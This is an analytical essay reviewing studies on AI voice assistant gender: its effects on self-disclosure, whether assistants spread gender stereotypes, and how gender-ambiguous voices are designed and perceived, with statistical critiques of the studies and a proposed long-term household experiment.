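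The female voice scored higher than the male voice on warmth (5.78 vs. 5.49) and slightly higher on competence (5.90 vs. 5.77). The competence result contradicts the usual stereotype that men are more competent, perhaps because the women thought a female voice suited a call about childbirth.

However, Sun and colleagues found no significant direct effect of the voice's gender on willingness to disclose. They still conclude that female voices increase this willingness, based on a statistical model that links the ratings in a chain. Women who found the assistant warm or competent expected more benefit from sharing information, and those who expected more benefit were more willing to share.

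A rough calculation shows how much the voice should have mattered if each link in this chain were causal. Judging by the paper's statistics, the female voice raised warmth by about 0.40 standard deviations and competence by about 0.21. The model's links from warmth to benefits and from benefits to willingness have strengths of 0.55 and 0.82:

0.40 × 0.55 × 0.82 ≈ 0.18

The routes through competence add about 0.10, bringing the total to 0.28 standard deviations. With 385 people, the margin of error for comparing the two voices is about 0.20, so the study had roughly a four in five chance of detecting an effect of 0.28 directly, but it found none. The chain also consists of correlations between answers to one questionnaire, and a woman who enjoyed the call may just have rated everything highly.

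Since every participant was a woman, the study could not distinguish a general advantage of female voices from a preference for one's own gender. It also measured what participants intended to disclose rather than what they actually disclosed, and a woman who is willing to share information in general may still say she is fine when the hospital asks about her mood. The researchers excluded anyone who left before the end, although hanging up is the clearest way to refuse to disclose.

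### What people admitted by telephone

Couper's team measured people's actual answers. In 2002, interviewers called Michigan residents and either asked the questions themselves or transferred the resident to an automated system. The system used a recorded human voice, a fairly human-sounding synthetic voice or a more mechanical one. Half the interviewers were women, and each kind of automated voice had a male and a female version. In all, 1,396 people finished the survey.

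People admitted to more when no human was asking:

| Admitted to | Live interviewer | Recorded voice | Human-like synthetic voice | Mechanical voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking several times a week or more | 13.5% | 16.4% | 18.5% | 17.8% |
| Ever smoking marijuana | 26.1% | 31.2% | 32.0% | 31.9% |
| Buying or renting a pornographic video in the past year | 4.3% | 7.6% | 7.9% | 9.8% |

Neither the gender of the voice nor whether it matched the listener's gender had a significant effect on any of the 12 measures of sensitive behaviour. The study could have missed a small effect, because the margin of error for comparing male and female automated voices is about six percentage points on a question such as the one on marijuana. But the researchers also saw no consistent pattern across the questions, and they probably would have if one gender reliably led people to disclose more.

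Researchers usually assume that more admissions mean more honesty. Couper's team could check this for bankruptcy, because some of the people they called had recently filed for it. Among those who answered, 90% told the automated system the truth, compared with 80% of those who spoke to an interviewer. But more people skipped the question on the automated system, and its advantage disappeared once the researchers counted skipped answers as failures to admit bankruptcy. Almost a quarter of the people transferred to the system dropped out, whatever the gender of the voice.

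These results conflict with a 2003 experiment by Nass and colleagues, described by Couper and colleagues, in which 100 people answered questions about their sexual behaviour by telephone. When the voice was female, people admitted more to a synthetic voice than to a recorded one. When it was male, they admitted more to the recorded voice. The result was only just statistically significant, with about 20 people in each condition. Couper's team had about 160 people for each automated voice and found no such pattern.

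Couper's experiment is old, and its system read out a fixed list of questions. A modern assistant can ask follow-up questions, which gives it many more chances to get people to disclose things. Still, the experiment is much better evidence about disclosure than a questionnaire on how warm a voice sounds.

### Counselling, dating and debt

Research on counselling also gives little reason to choose one gender. *Counseling Chatbot Design* (2024) tested a chatbot that conducted first interviews with people seeking help. The chatbot's gender had no independent effect on disclosure, but giving it a visual appearance made people disclose less. The review *From robots to chatbots* describes what appears to be the same experiment and adds that people felt more companionship with a chatbot of the opposite gender, which is the reverse of what matching predicts.

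In *An Exploratory Study of the Potential of Online Counseling for University Students*, human counsellors talked to students through avatars. Whether the avatar seemed to share the student's gender had no clear influence on how they communicated.

It may still be worth letting people choose a counsellor's gender. In *Impact of Conversational and Animation Features of a Mental Health App*, Six, Schlesener and colleagues (2025) let 209 students design their own virtual coach, including its gender, hoping this would make the students more comfortable with it. The study didn't measure disclosure, but comfort would be a good enough reason to offer the choice, particularly to someone who would otherwise not use the app.

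Where gender affected how much people said, it was because of what they thought the machine already knew. In *Eliciting information from people with a gendered humanoid robot* (Powers, Kramer and colleagues, 2005), a robot asked people about dating norms. People, and especially women discussing norms for women, used more words with a male robot than with a female one. The researchers had predicted this because they thought people would expect a female robot to know more about dating. But people can explain dating norms without confiding in the listener, so the longer answers may have contained nothing private.

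*Does Bot Gender Matter?* analysed real debt-collection calls made by AI agents and found that female voices increased the odds of a customer expressing an intention to repay by 28.3%. If half of customers would express that intention to a male voice, about 56% would to a female voice. The effect was stronger with customers who were uncooperative at first. A promise to pay isn't disclosure, but the result suggests that a voice can affect what people say when a call is tense.

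### Whether people prefer to confide in a machine

*The Potential of Chatbots for Emotional Support and Promoting Mental Well-Being* cites an experiment by Lucas and colleagues in which people were more willing to share personal information with an agent run by a machine than with one run by a human. According to *Better Data from AI Users*, a 2016 study found that people preferred an avatar interviewer for more sensitive topics and a human interviewer for less sensitive ones.

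In *Chatbots for embarrassing and stigmatizing conditions*, however, most people who read descriptions of medical problems said they would rather consult a doctor than a chatbot.

Recent experiments also suggest that seeming human can help. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes an experiment in which 22 adults disclosed more to a chatbot introduced as human than to an identical one introduced as a chatbot, though such a small sample is weak evidence. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, in which 492 people exchanged messages with partners whose answers came from either humans or a language model. In emotional conversations, people felt closer to the language model than to humans, but only when the researchers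 had labelled it as human.

People can also mistake a human for a machine. In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, people who exchanged messages with a human adviser tended to agree that they had chatted with a machine. Their agreement averaged 5.12, close to the 5.92 among people who had used a chatbot and well above the 3.10 among those who met an adviser face to face.

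In Couper's experiment, people disclosed more to an automated voice than to a live interviewer, but making the voice sound more mechanical did not increase disclosure further. This only partly supports the idea that people confide most in whatever seems least human. A company probably gains little by making a voice gender-neutral when people already know it is automated.

### What matters more than gender

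The evidence that an agent's own disclosures affect what people reveal is stronger than the evidence that its gender does. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) summarises several experiments in which people revealed more about themselves after an agent had done so, as long as what it revealed was relevant and appropriate. Kleinert and colleagues likewise argue that people felt close to the language model because of how much it disclosed. In *How self-disclosing chatbots influence student engagement*, a study of 40 students, participants reflected more deeply on academic stress when the chatbot talked about itself.

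Reciprocity doesn't always increase disclosure. In Sun's study, an assistant that expressed feelings seemed warmer, but the women were not significantly more willing to disclose. Sun and colleagues also cite research in which reciprocity made people feel manipulated, and some then stopped using the service or gave false information.

What people disclose also depends on what the assistant asks for. *Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)*, a survey about sexual health chatbots, found that people were more comfortable giving a chatbot sensitive health information than details that could identify them. A clinic might therefore learn more from patients by not asking for their names than by changing the chatbot's voice.

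The value of privacy assurances is harder to judge, because none of these experiments compared a promise of confidentiality with a change of voice. In Sun's model, expected benefits were much more strongly linked to willingness to disclose (0.82) than perceived risks were (−0.34). If those links are causal, telling patients how the hospital will use their answers to help them would encourage disclosure more than reassuring them about privacy. But people may then agree to share information without thinking much about the risks.

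Men and women may differ in how well they can protect their privacy. Campbell, Bobkova and Shrestha (2026), in *Gender-Based Heterogeneity in Youth Privacy-Protective Behavior for Smart Voice Assistants*, surveyed Canadians aged 16 to 24. Men and women saw similar risks in voice assistants (3.59 and 3.56 out of 5), but women were less confident that they could manage their privacy (2.84, versus 3.08 for men). Protections that depend on users finding the right setting may therefore work less well for women.

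### Consent to a persuasive voice

Sun and colleagues recommend female voices and emotional self-disclosure for calls to new mothers. They also observe that many of these women tend to overlook the risks of disclosure, and suggest that hospitals make them more aware. A hospital that followed both recommendations would warn patients about the risks of disclosure while using a voice and script designed to encourage it.

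The calls also ask whether hospital staff behaved unethically, and the answers go back to the hospital. A mother might reasonably want to know this before she complains. Her consent to a follow-up call about her health doesn't clearly cover sharing her complaint with the hospital.

People may find it harder to consent carefully when they speak. Grau, Zierau and Blohm (2026), in *The Impact Of Voice Interfaces On Strategic Misreporting During Self-Disclosure*, point out that speaking gives people less time to deliberate than typing, though it may also make them more concerned about the impression they give. Andrea Bonezzi, a researcher quoted in MedBound Times' *How voice technology influences what we reveal about ourselves*, says voice technology can increase or decrease disclosure, and wants stronger privacy protection for what people tell machines aloud.

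A company doesn't need special permission to pick a pleasant voice, especially when the voice's gender seems to have little effect on what people disclose. Why it picks the voice matters more. If a company picks a voice or script to get people to reveal more, it should tell them before the first sensitive question what it wants to know, who will receive the answers and that they can refuse. It should also let them change the voice or type instead.

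Suppose the bank in the earlier example wants customers to admit that they are struggling with debt. Replacing Marcus with Clara would probably make little difference. Customers might be much more likely to admit it if Clara said she had once fallen behind on her rent in Leeds, but those who confided in return would be responding to a story the bank had made up.

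## Whether assistants change how people see women

There is very little evidence on whether using an assistant changes how people see or treat women, an effect called stereotype spillover. People do stereotype assistants, and there is some weak evidence that assistants can bring gender stereotypes to mind, but neither finding shows that spillover happens. UNESCO's case against female assistants depends most on this effect. A 2026 experiment found no sign of spillover after a single conversation, but the effect is supposed to build up over years, so one conversation is a poor test of it.

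### Three claims that people run together

Suppose a customer of the bank in the earlier example finds Clara warmer than Marcus, although both read out the same script. The customer has applied a stereotype to a machine. If the customer then associates "woman" with "helpful" more readily for a few minutes, psychologists call that stereotype activation. Spillover would occur if years of talking to Clara made the customer less patient with women behind the bank's counter than years of talking to Marcus would have.

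| Claim | What a researcher has to measure |
|---|---|
| People apply stereotypes to assistants | How people rate or treat the assistant |
| Assistants activate stereotypes | How readily stereotypes come to mind during or just after use |
| Assistants cause spillover | How people see or treat human women afterwards |

Applying an old stereotype needn't strengthen it, and activation can fade before the person next meets a woman.

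Most experiments on trust, abuse and cooperation measured only how people rated or treated a machine. Some researchers describe such results carefully. Christopher Mayhorn, who supervised Goodman's dissertation, told National Geographic about a study in which people trusted a female voice more for advice on medication. He took it as evidence that people bring their own cultural biases to computers. Spillover would be the reverse, with computers changing how people see women.

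Others describe the same kind of evidence as though it showed spillover, usually using the word "reinforce". Staloch wrote that Martin and Mason's findings indicate that gendered technology "reinforces harmful gender stereotypes", but the findings concern how people described their devices and how attached they felt to them. Digital Trends' *UN finds voice assistants aren't helping combat sexist gender stereotypes* summarised UNESCO as suggesting that companies had already reinforced regressive ideas about women, but UNESCO had not measured whether they had.

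Vijeyarasa's UTS article cites figures on abuse, then claims that such conversations "mirror and reinforce" real-world misogyny. One of its examples is Luda, a Korean chatbot that users manipulated into answering sexual requests as an obedient "sex slave". Some people in Korean online communities called this a "crime without a victim". Whether they were right depends partly on whether abusing a chatbot changes how people see or treat women, which we can't tell from the number of people who abused Luda.

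Academic titles can also overstate the findings. Ross and colleagues used the word "amplify" in the title of their study of sexualised voices from the company ElevenLabs. Their listeners more often described the male voices as dominant and the female voices as submissive or sexualised. But one listener complained that the female voices "often felt very stereotyped and made me feel a bit gross", and someone who notices and dislikes a stereotype may well not absorb it.

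### How to measure spillover

The simplest method is to ask people what they think. *Nonbinary Voices for Digital Assistants*, a study of how people perceive such voices, used two established questionnaires. The Bem Sex Role Inventory lists traits that people associate with men or women, such as being assertive or gentle, and the Gender Role Stereotype Scale asks whether men or women ought to do particular jobs. If people use a list of traits to describe a voice, their answers show how they stereotype the voice. To test whether those stereotypes spill over to women, the questions have to be about human beings.

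These explicit scales are cheap to run and easy to interpret, but people know which answers look sexist. A participant who uses a female-voiced assistant for ten minutes and is then asked who should do the ironing can probably guess what the study is about. Such opinions are also fairly stable, so a questionnaire may miss a slight change.

An implicit association test tries to get round this by measuring speed. People sort words or pictures into categories as fast as they can, using two keys. In one round, women's names might share a key with words about assisting, and men's names with words about leading. In another round the pairings are reversed. Someone who associates women with assisting should sort faster in the first of these rounds. A simple version of the score is:

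score = (average time with the reversed pairing − average time with the stereotypical pairing) ÷ standard deviation of the person's times

If the averages are 850 and 750 milliseconds and the standard deviation is 250, the score is 0.4. Zero would mean no difference.

The test makes it harder to deliberately give the respectable answer, but the scores are noisy, and the same person can score quite differently a few weeks later. A high score may also reflect knowing about a stereotype rather than believing it. Psychologists still argue about how well the scores predict behaviour.

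The most convincing evidence would come from how people treat someone after using an assistant. Researchers could have participants assess a job applicant, or count how often participants interrupt a stranger they are working with. Such studies are expensive, and if every participant meets the same woman, the result may be specific to her. Hwang and Won came fairly close to this design by putting a voice agent into teams of men and women, but their main result was about how many ideas women produced when they were the only woman on the team, not how the men treated them.

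A study of behaviour also has to include men as the people being treated well or badly. Giving orders to a speaker all day might make someone curt with everybody, which would be a pity but would have nothing to do with gender, and a male voice wouldn't prevent it. Suppose W is how well participants treat a woman and M is how well they treat a man. Spillover from a female voice would be:

(W − M after a female assistant) − (W − M after a male assistant)

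A negative result would mean the female voice made people treat women worse relative to men. Measuring this effect well takes many participants, as it does for the interactions in the trust experiments.

### Whether assistants bring stereotypes to mind

In *Gender stereotypes and voice assistants* (2023), Dogruel and Joeckel tested whether voice assistants activate gender stereotypes. They ran two online experiments, with 140 and 397 people, in which the assistant had a male, female or gender-ambiguous voice. They also varied the topic of conversation and compared men's responses with women's. They found signs of small effects of the voice but no effect of the topic, although role congruity theory suggests that the topic should matter.

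If the true effects are small, mixed findings are to be expected. With three equal groups, the margin of error for comparing two voices is about 0.41 standard deviations in the smaller experiment and 0.24 in the larger one. If the voice had an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which psychologists would call small, even the larger experiment would have had only slightly more than a one in three chance of detecting it.

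Faces may activate stereotypes more than written descriptions do. Han and colleagues conclude this because the gender of their AI managers affected ratings when people saw a face, but not when they only read about the manager. This evidence is indirect, since the ratings measure what people thought of the managers, not which stereotypes came to mind. The paper also cites a 2022 study by Bastiansen and others for the point that weak cues, such as those from a text-only chatbot, often fail to activate stereotypes. *How Can I Help You?* suggests that a female voice is a stronger cue than a female name on a text chatbot, and recommends that researchers compare the two.

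If the effect of a voice is small, an assistant has little chance to strengthen stereotypes about women by bringing them to mind. But people may also learn an association slowly through repetition, even if each conversation has little effect on what comes to mind.

### The flattering travel agent

The clearest test of spillover here is an undergraduate thesis from Claremont McKenna College in California. In *Designed to Please*, Feuer (2026) had 202 people plan a simulated trip with a voice-based AI agent that was either male or female and either very sycophantic (flattering and agreeing with the user) or not. The sycophantic female agent is close to what UNESCO objected to. Feuer then measured participants' explicit and implicit gender stereotypes.

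In Feuer's thesis, neither the agent's gender nor its sycophancy affected how strongly participants endorsed stereotypes. Participants noticed the sycophancy, so the null result wasn't due to the flattery being too subtle. The sycophancy also had no effect on anything else Feuer measured, including warmth, competence and trust. The thesis's subtitle, "How Sycophantic AI Voices Reinforce Gendered Expectations", presumably reflects what Feuer expected to find.

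Participants also rated the male agent as warmer than the female one, the reverse of the usual stereotype. The particular voices might explain this. If people didn't see the female agent as the warm and helpful one, it was unlikely to teach them that women are warm and helpful. Men and women each had more emotional trust in the agent of their own gender, as in some of the experiments on cars.

Feuer's comparison of everyone who had a female agent with everyone who had a male one has a margin of error of about 0.28 standard deviations. But the worry is specifically about a woman who flatters, and only about 50 people had each combination of gender and manner. The margin is about 0.39 for comparing the flattering woman with the flattering man, and about 0.55 for testing whether flattery matters more in a female voice, so Feuer could have detected only a large effect of that last kind.

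Research on online images gives a rough idea of what to expect from assistants. *Online images amplify gender bias* reports an experiment in which 423 people took an implicit association test after extended exposure to online images, exposure to text, or neither. All three groups linked men with science and women with liberal arts. The link was 0.11 points stronger in the image group than in the control group (p = 0.005), while the text group fell in between and did not differ significantly from either. The researchers call this result suggestive. If the groups were equal in size, the p-value implies a difference of about a third of a standard deviation.

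If a female assistant had an effect of that size, Feuer would have had about a two in three chance of finding it with all 202 participants, and about a 40% chance when comparing only the flattering agents. So the thesis is some evidence against a quick effect as strong as that of the images, but weak evidence against anything smaller. Feuer concludes only that one brief interaction is unlikely to reinforce stereotypes.

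### Assistants that break the stereotype

Martin hopes that a male nursing robot or a female calculating robot could weaken stereotypes, but this hope needs the same kind of evidence as UNESCO's fear. Seaborn and colleagues cite research on the idea, including a 2023 study of whether a gender-ambiguous voice can reduce stereotypes when people interact with robots, and a 2021 "case for feminist robots" that challenge gender norms when they respond to abuse.

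Feuer's experiment also bears on this, although that wasn't its purpose. An assistant that flatters users and arranges their travel in a man's voice goes against the stereotype of the female helper. People who heard it endorsed stereotypes about as much as people who heard a woman's voice do the same job. So one session with either assistant didn't noticeably change how much people endorsed stereotypes.

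Claims that gendered assistants do harm and claims that they do good should therefore meet the same standard of evidence. It would be odd to dismiss the harm for lack of evidence and then recommend a female AI engineering tutor because it will change girls' ideas about engineering.

### Years of use, children and other countries

Even the longer studies are short compared with how long people keep a smart speaker. In a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, *Exploring Voice Agent Gender in a Running Coach Application*, O'Neill (2025) had 18 people run with a voice coach for three weeks and explored their reactions through surveys and interviews. The coach had a male, female or ambiguous voice, which O'Neill had first checked with 30 other people. The thesis shows that such a field study is feasible, but 18 people are too few for a precise comparison. Even if they were split evenly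 between only two voices, the difference between the groups would have a margin of error of about 0.92 standard deviations. A coach also gives the user instructions, whereas UNESCO is worried about female-voiced assistants that take instructions from the user.

What the assistant does may matter as much as how long people use it. *The Human-Computer Interaction@UCD Seminar*, an announcement by the Irish research centre ADAPT of a talk by Madeleine Steeds, warns that ordering a female voice to do simple tasks around the house may evoke a stereotypical housewife, but notes that there is little data on whether using such assistants is linked to stereotypical views. Planning a holiday with an AI agent is not much like telling a kitchen speaker to add milk to the shopping list, so Feuer's result may not apply to household tasks.

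Children would be the most useful group to study, because they are still learning what men and women do. But the experiments on children that Seaborn and colleagues list mostly concern how children perceive a robot's gender and which gender they prefer, so they provide little evidence about how children come to see women.

It is hard to tell by comparing countries whether assistants change how people see women. Seymour and colleagues found that researchers were concerned that assistants' feminine presentation persists across cultures, but there were exceptions. For years, Siri's default voice was a woman's in the United States and a man's in Britain. If spillover is strong, Americans' views of women should have worsened relative to those of the British after Siri arrived in 2011. But much else happened in both countries, and many British households had an Alexa with a female voice.

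A different problem with surveys that compare heavy users with other people is that people's existing views may affect which assistant they choose. *How Can I Help You?* examined whether hostile sexism, an openly antagonistic attitude towards women, influences which gender people consider appropriate for a conversational agent. If people with sexist views are more inclined to choose a female assistant, a survey will show more sexism among that assistant's users even if it has changed nobody's views. Randomly assigning people to assistants is the only reliable way to avoid this problem.

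### Why a single session can't settle it

If a study measures stereotypes only once, minutes after a conversation with an assistant, any shift it finds might not last, because first reactions often depend on novelty. *Gender-Ambiguous Voices and Social Disfluency* (2024) reports five studies with 3,684 people, who rated products less favourably when a gender-ambiguous voice described them. Unfamiliarity best explained the reaction, and the researchers conclude that more exposure can overcome it.

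A session could also miss an effect that accumulates. Suppose each day's use of an assistant strengthens a stereotype by an amount e, and a fraction k of the accumulated effect fades before the next day. The effect stops growing when the daily gain equals the daily loss, which happens at:

long-run effect = e ÷ k

Suppose each day of using an assistant shifts how people see women by 0.01 standard deviations. If a tenth of the accumulated effect fades each day, the total levels off at 0.1 standard deviations, a small effect. If only a hundredth fades, it levels off at 1, a very large one. A one-day experiment could not distinguish these cases, and it would need over 300,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.01.

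These numbers are invented, and real learning is more complicated. People may get used to an assistant and stop noticing its voice. They also meet real women every day, who presumably influence their views of women more than Alexa does. Researchers can estimate e, rather poorly, from a laboratory session, but they can't work out the effect of years of use without also knowing k, which is missing.

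Most participants have also been hearing female voices from phones and cars for years, so an experiment adds one more conversation to thousands. If assistants have already affected these people as much as they will, comparing people who spent a few minutes with a female voice to people who spent a few minutes with a male voice will show no difference, even though the harm is real. Stereotypes that were strong before assistants existed may also have too little room to grow for an experiment to detect a change.

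### A study that could

A decisive test would recruit households that don't yet have a smart speaker and randomly give each one an assistant with a male or female voice, identical in every other way. Researchers could then measure how people's views of women change over time. Some households would have to go without an assistant until the study ends, to show whether assistants of either kind have an effect. It makes sense to assign whole households because everyone at home, including children, hears the same speaker.

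The researchers would measure stereotypes before the speaker arrives, then after six months, one year and two years. They should use explicit scales and an implicit test, and measure behaviour towards both men and women. A different organisation should run the behavioural part as an apparently unrelated study, so that participants don't connect it with the speaker. Removing the speakers at the end and retesting participants a month later would give an estimate of k.

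Some families will switch voices, but the researchers should still analyse them by the voice they were assigned. Families who switch may differ from those who don't, so dropping them would bring back self-selection. Records of how often each household used the speaker would show whether any effect grows with use.

The study would need to be large but feasible. If the smallest effect worth worrying about is 0.1 standard deviations, comparing two voices with an 80% chance of detecting it takes about 3,100 people. Members of a household resemble one another, so each extra member adds less information than a stranger would. With three people per household and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the sample has to be 1.4 times larger, or about 4,400. If a quarter drop out, the researchers should start with about 5,900 people in roughly 2,000 households, plus those who go without a speaker.

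Google may have already done the hardest part of an experiment in 2019, when it began assigning male and female voices at random to new Assistant users in nine countries. If it recorded who got which voice, researchers could survey a random sample from each group, with their consent, and compare their views of women years later. This would cost far less than buying 2,000 speakers. Many of these people will have changed voices or bought other devices, which would dilute any difference, but Google has enough users to make up for much of that.

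Neither version would detect every effect UNESCO has in mind. If female assistants change a whole culture, through advertisements, jokes and films as well as use at home, people whose assistants have male voices will be affected too, and the two groups will look alike. Researchers could partly address this by assigning voices to entire towns, though residents would still be exposed to the wider culture through television and the internet.

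## Whether a voice can be heard as neutral

Most people still lean towards calling a gender-ambiguous voice male or female, though they are less sure than with other voices. In a German experiment, only 20% of listeners placed such a voice exactly in the middle of the scale. Supporters of neutral voices can argue that a voice doesn't have to sound genderless to weaken stereotypes. Some evidence supports this, but it concerns how people see machines, not how they see women.

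### How designers make an ambiguous voice

Mooshammer and Etzrodt put the average pitch (fundamental frequency) of men's voices at 100 to 120 hertz and of women's at 200 to 220 hertz. They cite research in which voices between about 145 and 165 hertz sound ambiguous in gender.

Listeners also use formants, the resonances of the throat and mouth. A rough model treats this space as a tube that is closed at the vocal folds and open at the lips. If L is the length of the tube and c is the speed of sound, then:

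lowest formant ≈ c ÷ 4L

The vocal tract, the tube from the vocal folds to the lips, is about 17 centimetres long in men and 14.5 in women. If sound travels through it at 350 metres per second, the lowest formant, or resonance, is calculated to be about 515 hertz for a man and 603 for a woman, 1.17 times as high. Measurements of real vowels give ratios of 1.15 to 1.2.

Changing the pitch alone isn't enough to make a voice sound neutral. Raising a man's pitch from 110 hertz to 155 is an increase of about 41%, but his formants need to rise by only about 8% to be halfway to a woman's. If the software leaves the formants unchanged, the result may sound like a man speaking in a high voice. If it raises every frequency by 41%, the formants end up far above a typical woman's.

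Intonation, the rise and fall of the voice, is also a cue to gender. *Creating Inclusive Voices for the 21st Century* (Danielescu, Horowit-Hendler and colleagues, 2023) describes a non-binary synthetic voice called Sam. Its developers recorded an actor who used a range of masculine and feminine ways of speaking, then revised the voice after surveying non-binary people. Accenture (2021), which presented Sam in a video, says the voice relies on speech patterns and intonation as well as pitch. *Gender-ambiguous voice generation through feminine speaking style transfer in male voices* (2024) describes a different method, which gives existing male voices a more feminine style.

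De Cet, Obaid and Torre (2025), in *Breaking the Binary*, reviewed 36 studies that used ambiguous voices, and found that some researchers had adjusted only the pitch. The reviewers also analysed the four voices they could obtain. They drew on the advice of teachers who help people make their voices fit their gender identity, and who consider resonance and "weight" (how heavy or light a voice sounds) as well as pitch:

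| Voice | Average pitch | Resonance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam | 143 Hz (ambiguous) | Feminine | Masculine |
| Can_1 | 138 Hz (ambiguous) | Feminine | Feminine |
| Can_2 | 158 Hz (ambiguous) | Masculine | Feminine |
| Mini | 249 Hz (feminine) | Masculine | Masculine |

When 180 people in Britain rated the voices, Sam and the two Can voices seemed about equally ambiguous, and more so than Mini. So a mid-range pitch probably helps, and different combinations of the other cues can work about equally well. But four voices are too few to show designers exactly how to make an ambiguous voice, and Mini was also the only one with an Indian accent.

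### What listeners hear

Mooshammer and Etzrodt, of the Technical University of Dresden, ran the German experiment in 2020 with 343 people. They altered one synthetic voice to make male, female and ambiguous versions of an assistant called Kim, a unisex name in Germany. Each person heard one version state a fact about aeroplanes, penguins or love, and rated its voice from 1 (male) to 5 (female).

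The 113 people who heard the ambiguous version gave it an average rating of 2.82, close to the midpoint. But 46% chose a rating on the male side and 34% one on the female side. That difference, about 52 people against 38, could easily be chance. Only about a quarter of listeners used either end of the scale, compared with about 90% for the clearly male and female versions. The midpoint meant "neither" or "I cannot judge", so even the 20% who chose it may include people who heard a gender but couldn't decide which.

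Results vary between voices. Mooshammer and Etzrodt cite a study in which 50 people judged the robot Pepper with an ambiguous voice, and 30% heard neither gender while 64% heard a male. Half of Q's listeners couldn't tell its gender. Results also depend on how the question is asked. In older research on human voices, people who had to choose between "male", "female" and "other" tended to pick a gender, while people with a graded scale reported some ambiguity.

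Asking people to name a voice is another way to find out what they hear. *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants* used an ambiguous voice made by raising the pitch of a masculine one by two semitones, or about 12%. In a pilot test, the voice was rated 3.25 on average, where 3 was ambiguous and 5 masculine, which was not significantly different from 3. But people gave it gender-ambiguous names only 66.7% of the time, so about a third of the names presumably suggested a man or a woman. Finding no significant difference in a pilot doesn't prove that a voice is neutral, and people may hear it differently once it belongs to an assistant they are using.

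In another study that Mooshammer and Etzrodt cite, 20% of participants called Alexa neutral or something else, rather than male or female, even though it has a woman's name and, by default, a woman's voice. A company might therefore be able to make an assistant seem less gendered by changing how people think of it, without changing its voice.

### Three meanings of "ambiguous"

Researchers mean different things when they call a voice ambiguous or neutral, and only five of the 36 papers in *Breaking the Binary* defined their term. One said that people cannot recognise the speaker's gender. Another said that different people would assign the voice different genders. A third said that a voice can be "pulled into being seen as either male or female". These are different outcomes, but all three can produce the same average. Here are some invented ratings on the Dresden scale:

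| What happens | Talking about aeroplanes | Talking about love | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each listener hears no gender | Everyone chooses 3 | Everyone chooses 3 | 3 |
| Listeners disagree | Half choose 1, half choose 5 | Half choose 1, half choose 5 | 3 |
| Context decides | Everyone chooses 2 | Everyone chooses 4 | 3 |

The spread of the ratings helps to show whether listeners heard a voice as neutral or disagreed about its gender. In the Dresden study, the standard deviation for the ambiguous voice was 1.26. It would have been zero if everyone had chosen the midpoint and about 1.41 if equal numbers had chosen each of the five ratings, so listeners mostly disagreed. Some researchers select voices for this disagreement. One team treated a voice as ambiguous because 58% of listeners heard a male and 42% a female, although each listener may have been certain.

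A better questionnaire would ask separately how feminine and how masculine each voice sounds, as *Designing Robot Identity* (2024) did. This can distinguish a voice that sounds like both from one that sounds like neither. To find out whether context changes what one person hears, researchers would need to play that person the same voice in several contexts, whereas the Dresden participants heard it in only one.

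### Whether the topic decides

Sutton (2020), in *Gender Ambiguous, not Genderless*, argues that listeners assign gender to a voice and that it isn't a property of the voice itself. Listeners also judge gender from an assistant's other features, which can make a genderless voice redundant. Sutton was responding to UNESCO's report and Q appearing in the same year, which might lead people to think that an assistant with a genderless voice can't be sexist. Later papers sometimes cite Sutton's as evidence of what listeners do, but it is an essay, and its prediction that an ambiguous voice will take on the gender of its topic needed testing.

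Mooshammer and Etzrodt's experiment gives only partial support to the idea that the topic affects whether people hear an ambiguous voice as male or female. Whether Kim talked about aeroplanes, penguins or love had no significant effect on how male or female the voice seemed. But people who thought their topic was female rated the voice about two points more female than those who thought theirs was male.

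The researchers take this to mean that how people perceived the topic influenced how they heard the voice. But people rated both after listening, so someone who heard Kim as a woman may have judged the topic more feminine as a result. Only the topic itself was randomly assigned, and it had no detectable effect.

But the experiment could have missed a real effect. Listeners rated love 1.21 points more feminine than aeroplanes, and their ratings of the voice rose by about half a point for each point more feminine they found the topic. If the topic was the cause, switching from aeroplanes to love should have raised the voice's rating by about 0.6 points. With about 38 listeners per topic, the margin of error is nearly 0.6 points, so the study had little more than an even chance of detecting an effect of that size.

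Listeners' own stereotypes had no significant effect either. Mooshammer and Etzrodt measured these by asking whether men or women should do things like decorating the house or proposing marriage. Their measure of stereotypes about women was not very reliable, so this is weak evidence that stereotypes make no difference. The listener's gender didn't matter, but older people heard the voice as slightly more female (p = 0.048).

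### Less trust in ambiguous voices

*Trust in gendered voice assistants* (2025), a later Dresden paper, found that people trusted an ambiguous voice less than male and female ones in several respects. One might expect the opposite if people heard whichever gender suited the topic, because an ambiguous voice would then always fit its role. The result held whether the researchers classified the voice by its acoustics or by what listeners heard. Even when listeners assigned the voice a gender, they didn't necessarily respond to it as they did to a clearly male or female one. The paper has the same design and number of participants as the 2022 one, so it is probably a further analysis of that experiment and not an independent test.

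The paper's explanation is that people distrust what they find hard to categorise. If so, the distrust may fade with familiarity, as the experiments on product descriptions suggested. But people may also distrust ambiguous voices because they sound worse. In *Generating Multilingual Gender-Ambiguous Text-to-Speech Voices* (2022), listeners rated male-sounding voices as more natural than ambiguous ones. The researchers suspect that a voice seems natural partly because its gender is plausible. If they are right, better audio would solve only part of the problem.

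Some people like gender-ambiguous voices. *Breaking the Binary* describes one study in which 26 of 65 people preferred the ambiguous voice to a gendered one, and another in which women trusted it more than men did. A company could reasonably offer such a voice as an option even if it would be unpopular as the default.

### What non-binary people think

Evidence conflicts on whether non-binary people like ambiguous voices most. Danielescu and colleagues tested Sam with 1,010 people, about a tenth of whom did not identify exclusively as male or female. Listeners in general liked Sam less than the masculine and feminine voices, but non-binary listeners were more positive about it, particularly its trustworthiness and intelligence.

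*Hearing Ambiguity* (De Cet, Seaborn and colleagues, 2025) found the reverse when 74 men, 74 women and 74 non-binary people in Britain rated six ambiguous voices, including Sam. Non-binary participants found the voices less trustworthy and less humanlike than men and women did, and disliked them more than women did.

The voice people heard accounted for about 21% of the variation in trust, and their own gender for about 2%. Sam scored lowest, averaging 3.72 on a scale from 0 to 6, while a voice called Fable averaged 5.34. Fable was the only voice with a British accent, which probably helped with British listeners. The paper's statistics also imply that the analysis counted each person's six ratings as if they came from six people, which makes differences between groups look more certain than they are.

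Half the participants were told beforehand that the voices were ambiguous. According to the paper's abstract, this made non-binary people more critical, but in its results section, the non-binary participants who *weren't* told trusted the voices least and disliked them most. Perhaps some of them heard only a strange or badly made voice without the explanation.

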